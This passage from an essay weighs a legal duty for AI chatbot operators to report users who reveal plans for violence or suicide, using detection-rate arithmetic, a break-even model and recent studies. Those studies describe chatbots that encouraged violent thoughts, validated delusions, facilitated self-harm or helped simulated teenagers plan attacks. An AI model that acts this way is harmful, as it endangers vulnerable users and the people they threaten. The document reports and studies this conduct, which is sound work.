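Operators that do not turn high-risk users away may instead report too many people. Diab argues that a duty would give companies a strong incentive to report ambiguous messages, leaving the police to find out which threats were real. Most laws on therapists' warnings create a similar incentive. Soulier and colleagues found that the state statutes protect therapists who break confidentiality in good faith, so therapists face little legal risk for an unnecessary warning but may be sued for failing to give a necessary one.

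Over-reporting is likely because very few users are planning to kill anyone. Suppose an operator has a billion users, and in a year 1,000 of them reveal in their chats that they are planning a killing. Suppose also that its software flags 99% of those 1,000 and only 0.1% of everyone else, which is far more accurate than any real system is likely to be. The software would flag 990 people who were planning a killing and about a million who weren't, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be right.

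Human review would greatly reduce the number of false reports. Suppose reviewers recognize 90% of the planners the software flagged and mistakenly pass on 1% of the harmless users it flagged. The police would then receive about 10,900 reports instead of a million, and about one in 12 would concern a real planner.

A reporting duty could undo some of this improvement by making reviewers afraid to dismiss a case. Suppose they became more cautious and passed on 95% of the planners but also 5% of the harmless users:

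| Who decides on the report | Planners reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Reviewers who use their best judgment | 891 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Reviewers who fear missing a case | 941 | 50,000 | 2% |

The more cautious reviewers catch 50 more planners and report 40,000 more harmless people, or 800 for each additional planner. Some lawmakers might accept that trade-off to prevent 50 killings. But the police could not investigate 51,000 reports as carefully as 11,000, so they might act on fewer of the real threats.

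Concealment would make the reports even less accurate. If a quarter of the planners stopped revealing their plans, reviewers using their best judgment would report about 670 of them instead of 891. The number of harmless users reported would stay near 10,000, because people who are only venting or writing fiction have less reason to change what they type. The police would then have more reason to ignore each report.

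Reviewing flags also takes staff. At ten minutes per case, a million flags would occupy about 80 full-time reviewers for a year. If the software raised a million false alarms every week, an operator would need more than 4,000. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing content it had to review. A law that required quick reports without requiring enough reviewers would encourage an operator to forward whatever its software flagged.

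Reviewers also miss real danger. In a California lawsuit, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human team reviewed the account the next day. His chats named people he was targeting, and one conversation was titled "Violence list expansion", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The suit alleges that OpenAI still failed to suspend his access or warn anyone he had named, which would mean the reviewers missed a danger that the software had caught.

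OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about 800 a year. That is fewer than in any row of the table, which suggests that OpenAI now reports very selectively. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it is judging cases well or missing many of them.

The closest precedent for a duty to report threats is the duty to report child sexual abuse material. The CyberTipline received about 36 million reports in 2023. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police were overwhelmed and often could not tell which reports to prioritize, partly because many contained too little information. This happened even though software can match many abuse images to known copies. There is no comparable list of known threats, and a serious threat may be one that nobody has written before.

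The comparison may overstate how many reports a law on threats would bring, because such a law could require reports only of credible and imminent danger, and most abuse reports come from social media and messaging services. But it suggests that lawmakers should work out in advance how many reports the police can handle. They could also protect operators from liability when trained reviewers dismiss a case in good faith, which would give reviewers less reason to report someone they believe to be harmless.

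### Why an operator might look less

A duty that applies only to threats an operator knows about gives the operator a reason to avoid learning about them. Lior acknowledges that an overly broad duty could lead companies to avoid monitoring entirely. But she argues that courts would probably reject willful blindness, given clear evidence that chatbots can be involved in serious harm.

Her reply is convincing for an operator that switches off a working detection system the day after a reporting law passes, but less so for one that never built such a system. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact probably exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An operator with hundreds of millions of users can be sure that some are planning violence without suspecting anyone in particular.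 It could also say, perhaps truthfully, that it did not monitor conversations because it wanted to protect privacy.

A negligence rule like *Tarasoff*'s is harder to escape because it also covers what a therapist should have known, so a court could ask whether a reasonable operator would have looked for threats. But companies can still look less by flagging only the most explicit threats, deleting old chats sooner or hiring fewer reviewers. Each of these decisions has an ordinary business explanation, and a court might struggle to determine whether the company made it to avoid learning about threats.

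Flags can also become evidence against the operator that recorded them. Lior describes *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father sued after his son's suicide, alleging that Google's systems had flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Google could have reduced its legal risk by acting on the flags, which would have given the son a chance of help, but it could also have reduced that risk without helping him, by never generating flags.

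The child abuse statute has the same loophole, and its results are mixed. Apple made 267 CyberTipline reports in 2023, while Google made about 1.5 million. The companies offer different services, but that doesn't fully explain such a large gap, and in 2022 Apple had abandoned a plan to scan photos in its cloud storage. A company can therefore search for abuse material much less than its competitors do and still comply with the law.

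On the other hand, the statute has not stopped AI companies from looking for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool in November 2026. The duty may have directed the company's attention to this material. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a time when OpenAI's investigators searched for child exploitation material, fraud and foreign influence operations but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. A company that must report something usually needs staff and procedures for doing so, which may make searching easier. But public disgust at child abuse gives companies another strong reason to search, and they might feel less pressure to search private chats for threats.

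OpenAI's encryption plans show how hard it can be to tell whether an operator is protecting users' privacy or deliberately avoiding knowledge of threats. In a post about its dispute with the New York Times over users' chats, the company said it intends to encrypt ChatGPT messages on the user's device so that nobody else can read them, "even OpenAI". Automated systems would still look for safety problems, and a small team of reviewers might see the most serious cases, including threats to someone's life. If the software works well, most users would gain privacy and the company could still report a planned killing. But reviewers could not correct the software's mistakes by reading the surrounding conversations unless the system were designed to give them access, and outsiders would find it hard to check what the software missed.

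Lawmakers could reduce operators' incentive to monitor less by setting a minimum standard for detection, but in the United States a requirement to scan could turn operators into agents of the government. Lawmakers could instead require each operator to publish how it looks for threats, how many conversations it flags and how many of those its staff read. The public could then see whether an operator cut its monitoring after a reporting law took effect.

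### Restrictions that operators adopt for other reasons

OpenAI's planned limits and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats with minors show that operators will restrict users under enough pressure, but they don't show what a reporting duty would do, because neither company was under one. Both had been sued over users' deaths, and a group of US states had opened an investigation of OpenAI while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. Some restrictions, such as refusing to explain how a past attacker obtained a gun, may be good safety measures rather than attempts to avoid liability.

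These pressures would continue after a reporting law passed, so anyone who later found more bans and shorter conversations could easily blame the law for changes that began before it. The law's effect might be small, because companies that fear lawsuits have already adopted many of the restrictions it could encourage. A clear duty might even give operators less reason to ban high-risk users or end their conversations, if reporting a user protected the operator from being sued over what that user did next. A mandatory duty similarly lets a therapist give a warning and continue treatment.

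A vague duty with heavy penalties would probably have the opposite effect. An operator that could not tell which threats it had to report would have the same problem as Washington's therapists after *Volk*, and could respond by refusing to discuss violence with anyone who seemed upset. If the duty also covered suicide, operators might refuse to discuss that too, even with people who have no other support.

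If one country or state adopted a reporting duty before others, researchers could separate its effect from these other pressures. They would compare rates of bans, ended chats and referrals there and elsewhere, before and after the law took effect. Lawsuits and public criticism tend to change a company's rules everywhere, so a change in only one place would more likely come from the law. OpenAI's first safety report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, and the company plans to update it every six months. The reports could provide a baseline if they break these figures down by country, but OpenAI has not promised to publish those figures.

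## Whether the therapy findings carry over to AI chat

Chatbot users probably hold back for many of the same reasons as therapy patients, so the evidence on disclosure in therapy is a reasonable guide to how they would react to a reporting duty. Edwards's estimates of extra deaths are a much poorer guide, because any rise in deaths depends both on how many people stay silent and on how much talking would have helped them. Talking to a chatbot may help less than therapy does, and it may harm some users.

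### A break-even model

The earlier example of 100 patients assumed that nobody warned the police or a victim before the duty existed. Operators already refer some users, so a model for chatbots has to include those referrals. Consider only the people who would tell a chatbot that they intend to kill someone if there were no reporting duty:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *b* | Chance that the conversation itself averts harm |
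| *a* | Chance that a report averts harm |
| *r*₀ | Share of these people whom the operator reports without a duty |
| *r*₁ | Share whom it reports under a duty, among those who still disclose |
| *d* | Share who fall silent because of the duty |

If the two chances simply add up, each person's chance of being stopped is *b* + *r*₀*a* without the duty. Under the duty it is *b* + *r*₁*a* for those who keep talking and zero for those who fall silent. The duty therefore helps if

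(1 − *d*)(*b* + *r*₁*a*) > *b* + *r*₀*a*

and, when *b* is positive, it breaks even at

*d* = (*r*₁ − *r*₀)*a* / (*b* + *r*₁*a*).

Suppose a report averts harm 30% of the time, the conversation alone averts it 5% of the time, and the duty raises the share of people reported from 5% to 25%. Without the duty, conversations avert harm in 50 of 1,000 cases and voluntary reports in another 15, for a total of 65. With the duty, the total is 125, or 12.5%, if everyone keeps talking. If 48% stop talking, 12.5% of the remaining 520 is 65, the same total as without the duty.

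| Value of the conversation (*b*) | Share already reported (*r*₀) | Silence at which the duty breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 48% |
| 20% | 5% | 22% |
| 5% | 20% | 12% |

As in the earlier example, a more helpful conversation lowers the break-even point. A duty would also add few reports if the operator already reports most of the cases it covers. Fewer users might react to such a small change, but heavy publicity could still frighten many of them, as the Snowden revelations apparently did to Wikipedia readers.

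These values are invented, and nobody has measured any of the five quantities for chatbot users. Adding the chances slightly overstates the total, because a conversation and a report may both stop the same person. Treating the two chances as independent lowers the 22% to 18% and barely changes the 48%. A bigger problem is that *a* may fall as *r*₁ rises, because the additional reports would probably be less certain and police would have more false alarms to check.

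### Where therapy and chat differ

| | Therapy | AI chat | Case for a duty in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the conversation | Repeated sessions with a trained person who can arrange medication or a hospital bed | Instant replies at any hour, of uneven quality | Stronger if chat helps less |
| Expected confidentiality | Professional secrecy with exceptions | No professional secrecy, though some users assume it | Unclear |
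| Notice of the duty | Often given only after a threat | In policies users may never read, but an operator could notify everyone at once | Weaker if the notice is prominent |
| Finding the user and the victim | The therapist usually knows the patient's name and history | The operator may have only an email or internet address, and often no victim's name | Weaker |
| Reports without a duty | Some therapists warned victims before 1976 | Some operators refer users to the police | Weaker the more they already refer |
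| Detection without open disclosure | What a therapist notices in a session | Everything the user types, including related questions | Stronger |

Lior argues that a duty like *Tarasoff*'s might be easier to apply to software than to therapy, because software has weaker norms of confidentiality. This is a good reply to the objection that reporting betrays the user, but it doesn't show that users would keep talking. Some users wrongly assume that the law protects their chats, and a well-publicized duty might surprise them more than it would a therapy patient who had signed a form listing the exceptions to confidentiality.

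How an operator tells users about the duty could matter as much as the law itself. Therapists who seldom explained the limits of confidentiality probably kept *d* low. An operator could do the same by mentioning the duty only in its terms of use, though this would stop working once an arrest made the news. Showing every user a notice would be more honest, but it would warn people planning violence or suicide before they had typed anything.

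A report from an operator may also be less likely to protect someone than a report from a therapist. A therapist can tell the police who the patient is and often whom the patient has threatened. If operators' trouble identifying people halved *a* from 30% to 15%, the break-even value in the first row of the table of break-even values would fall from 48% to 34%.

However, an operator may detect a plan that the user never states. Someone who stops writing about wanting to kill a former partner may still ask about her work schedule and how to buy a gun. If the operator could still report 10% of the people who stopped disclosing their intent, the break-even point in that row would rise from 48% to 63%. Therapists have less evidence of unstated plans, because most patients don't plan a killing during sessions.

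US law already permits operators to report emergencies, so a reporting duty would resemble a state's move from a discretionary duty to a mandatory one. Edwards found no increase in homicide under discretionary duties, but his estimate was too imprecise to show that the current arrangement for chatbots is safe. Calculating *r*₀ from OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals a quarter would also require knowing how many users were planning to kill someone.

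### How chatbots answer violent and suicidal users

No study has measured *b*. Studies of how chatbots answer people who express violent or suicidal thoughts give only indirect evidence about what those people do next.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people reportedly harmed by chatbot use. The researchers confirmed that 82 of the messages expressed violent thoughts about others. Within the next three messages, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in 33% of cases and discouraged violence in 17%. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

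The chatbots did better with the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%.

One passage of the paper gives the share of violent messages that met with encouragement as 17%, but the introduction and the chart both give it as a third. The 17% is probably the share that met with discouragement, put there by mistake.

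The researchers recruited people who reported harm, so these results describe conversations that had already gone badly. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, and OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made that model too eager to please. The figures therefore can't be applied to everyone who mentions violence to a chatbot, but they show that *b* could be negative for some people.

Members of the same team later tested newer models on excerpts from many of these conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave each model a real conversation up to a user's message and had software judge the model's reply. The table shows the share of replies that facilitated or discouraged harm.

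| Model | Facilitated violence | Discouraged violence | Facilitated self-harm | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies, mostly GPT-4o | 14.6% | 19.1% | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 9.3% | 7.2% | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.7% | 51.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 14.9% | 20.6% | 7.0% | 37.4% |

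GPT-5.4 almost never facilitated violence and discouraged it far more often than GPT-4o did. Grok 4.20 facilitated harm about as often as the original chatbots. However, the excerpts about violence came from only four people, and the test always continued with the original chatbot's replies, so a better model could not steer the conversation elsewhere. GPT-5.4 was also less reliable with longer histories. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of replies with the usual short history, but in 41% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A good score on short conversations may therefore overstate how well a chatbot would respond to someone who has confided in it for months.

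Chatbots can rank very differently on another test. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues, and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Claude discouraged the attack in 76% of responses, and Perplexity assisted in all of them. Claude did worse in *DelusionEval*, which tested a different version of it in a different situation. A stranger asking for help with an attack is easier to recognize than a user whose violent ideas have grown out of a long, affectionate conversation.

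In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had software play users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The simulated user tried to provoke a harmful reply, so the results show what can happen more than what usually happens. Concerning chatbot behavior was most common when the software simulated psychosis or mania, and it increased as conversations went on. The researchers suggest that such conversations go wrong because replies that might comfort most people, such as agreement and reassurance, could reinforce the beliefs that made these users vulnerable. Newer versions of the chatbots generally did better, except for Grok.

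Newer chatbot versions don't handle suicidal users better in every respect. Nepal and colleagues had simulated suicidal users turn down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, and in all five pairs of old and new versions, the new one stopped sooner. Only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. The Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation but still asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but almost never asked about safety once the user changed the subject. Nobody knows which approach prevents more deaths.

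### Evidence that talking to a chatbot helps

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 75% of participants often found their conversations with AI helpful or relieving, and only 3% often found them harmful. Among the 107 participants who said that staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very or extremely important to them, 61% said AI helped with this often or almost every time.

In the same survey, participants with suicidal thoughts in the past year benefited about as much as the others but reported more harmful experiences. Of all participants, 54% had seen a chatbot normalize harmful behavior, discourage them from talking to other people or reinforce an unfounded belief. Among the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital that year, the share was 90%. People who are more unwell may prompt worse replies, or may notice and remember them more, so these results do not show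 that the chatbots made anyone's condition worse.

Randomized trials give better evidence of benefit, but for people with less urgent problems. *The Digital Mirror* describes a trial by Heinz and colleagues of 210 people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Those who used a chatbot designed for therapy for a month improved more than those on a waiting list. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that in another trial, distressed university students who used an AI program had less anxiety after 12 weeks than students in face-to-face group therapy. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, that trial's investigators considered AI best suited to early intervention or to use alongside other care.

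*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It followed 299 adults who used a mental health chatbot, and their average symptoms fell substantially by ten weeks. But 57% belonged to a group that did not respond, and the study had no control group, so we can't tell how many would have improved without the chatbot.

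None of this establishes a value of *b* for someone about to act. Varadarajan and colleagues note that trials tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions and to test specialized chatbots, whereas most people in a crisis will open whichever general chatbot they already use. The trials also measured symptoms, and would have needed far more participants to detect a difference in suicides. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how chatbots respond and calls for studies of what happens to users afterward.

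For suicidal users, *b* is probably positive on average, since most of those surveyed found AI helpful and chatbots now nearly always suggest a crisis service at first. There is no comparable evidence of benefit for violent users, and for them *b* is more plausibly near zero. It could be negative on a service that readily helps with attacks.

### When the conversation itself does harm

If conversations cause more harm than they avert, *b* is negative, and silence prevents the harm that the conversations would have caused. For example, suppose conversations lead to 50 more violent acts per 1,000 people, with the other values unchanged from the first row of the break-even table. Without a duty, voluntary reports avert 15 acts, leaving a net increase of 35. Under a duty, reports avert 75 if everyone keeps talking, for a net reduction of 25. If everyone falls silent, the net effect is zero. The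 duty therefore helps whatever share of users fall silent, because both results are better than an increase of 35.

With a more harmful chatbot, silence is better than disclosure even under the duty. If conversations lead to 100 more violent acts per 1,000 people and reports avert 75, open conversation still adds 25, so the best result is for nobody to talk to the chatbot about violence. If *b* is only very slightly negative, so that voluntary reports avert more harm than the conversations cause, enough silence can still make a duty counterproductive.

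This reversal depends on the harmful conversation ending when users hide their intent, and it may not end. A user who hides the wish to kill a neighbor can keep telling the chatbot that the neighbor is spying on him, and the chatbot can keep agreeing. Hiding the intention could also make the conversation more dangerous, because a chatbot that refuses to help an obvious attacker may help someone who seems to be writing a thriller. Suppose *b* is 5% for people who disclose, but conversations with people who hide their intention lead to 50 additional violent acts per 1,000. The break-even point then falls from 48% to 34%.

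Reports from people who believe a chatbot caused harm suggest that this kind of hidden harm is possible. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts from users and their relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians identified delusional beliefs in 102 of the accounts, and in about half of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Four accounts described a suicide and five described harm to other people. The accounts are unverified and came only from people who wanted to report harm, so they cannot show how often chatbots cause harm or whether the users would have become ill anyway.

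Even if *b* is negative, deterring users from talking protects people only indirectly. An operator that can detect a violent user well enough to report them can also change how its chatbot responds. Improving the replies would remove the harm even for people who are never reported. But it would also make users' silence more damaging, so a reporting duty that made sense for a harmful chatbot might not make sense for a better one.

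### How far the analogy holds

Many people use chatbots for the kind of talk that the *Tarasoff* dissenters wanted to protect. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, only 34% of participants wanted AI to act like a therapist, but large majorities wanted things a therapist provides, such as help organizing their thoughts and an occasional reality check. The researchers suggest that participants wanted parts of therapy without its procedures, including its reporting obligations. If so, a reporting duty would remove one of the reasons they chose a chatbot, and *d* could be higher than it is among therapy patients.

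Sex offenders in Maryland and survivors of partner violence reacted to other reporting rules in ways that support this argument. People would probably still worry about a visit from the police when typing to software.

But a similar reaction might not lead to a similar number of deaths. Edwards's 5% does not separate concealment from avoidance, so it can't be used as an estimate of *d* for ChatGPT. Even a perfect estimate for therapy would need adjusting for what a chatbot conversation achieves, how often operators already report, and what the police can do with a few pages of text from someone they may have trouble finding.

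Lior adds that predicting violence is hard even for trained therapists and asks how developers and moderators could be expected to do it. An operator sees far more cases than any therapist and could in principle learn which warning signs mattered, but it would need the police to tell it what happened after each referral.

The therapy research therefore mainly gives reason to expect that *d* will not be zero. It gives much less reason, especially for violence, to think that a duty on operators would increase deaths overall.

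### Violence

A narrow duty to report planned violence can save lives on balance even if many users start hiding their plans, because a report can lead police to warn the victim or seize a gun, while the conversation itself probably prevents few killings. With the values in the first row of the break-even table, the duty still saves lives if a third of would-be killers stop disclosing their plans, but not if half do. Nobody knows which fraction is closer to the truth.

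The argument depends on reports being useful, and violent intent is harder to recognize than suicidal intent. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, human reviewers confirmed 85% of the messages that software had flagged as suicidal but only 62% of those it had flagged as violent. The rest included role-play and other remarks that the software had misread. If an operator reports many of the people who write such messages, the police will contact some harmless users, a harm that the model leaves out.

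Cheon and colleagues propose an exception for concrete preparations. It would cover some attackers who never name a victim, but those attackers could avoid it by keeping their preparations out of the chat.

### Suicide and self-harm

The same formula gives a reason not to require police reports about suicidal users. Talking probably helps them more than it helps users who threaten others, and police can do less for someone in despair than for someone whose intended victim needs protection. Suppose that the conversation averts a suicide 15% of the time, that a police report does so 10% of the time, and that a duty raises the share of users reported from zero to 25%. The duty would then prevent fewer suicides than having no duty if more than 14% of suicidal users stopped disclosing their intent. Fear of hospitalization is already a common reason for hiding suicidal thoughts, so a duty could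 easily silence that many.

If an alert led a crisis counselor to contact the user, and that contact averted a suicide 20% of the time, the break-even point would rise to 25%. Fewer people would probably hide suicidal intent to avoid a phone call than to avoid the police. The advantage would disappear if the counselor routinely sent police to users' homes.

Alerts to relatives are more complicated, because many people turn to AI to avoid worrying their families. Lior suggests that even adults may need to name an emergency contact when they use a chatbot. Someone who chose the contact in advance has agreed to the alert, which should make it less frightening than a report to a stranger. But users who confide in AI because they have nobody they trust would need a crisis service instead. If they were forced to name someone, that person could make matters worse.

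A chatbot that sends no alert can still encourage a user to contact someone. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants whose chatbots suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to contact someone they trusted. The survey found no link between suggestions of professional help and contacting a professional. Participants with supportive friends may have received more suggestions to call them, so a trial would have to test whether the suggestions lead people to make contact. If they do, chatbots could raise *b* without giving users any new reason to hide their intent.

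Limiting a duty to violence would not fully protect suicidal users, because some would hear only that chatbots now report people to the police. Suppose the violence duty in the first row of the break-even table leads 20% of potential killers to hide their intent. It then prevents 35 more killings per 1,000 potential killers than voluntary reporting does. Suppose also that there are ten suicidal users for each potential killer, and that talking to the chatbot prevents a suicide 5% of the time. If 7% of the suicidal users hide their thoughts because they mistakenly expect to be reported, the resulting 35 extra suicides cancel the benefit. A notice about the duty should therefore state plainly that the operator will not report suicidal thoughts to the police, if the law and the operator's own policy make this true.
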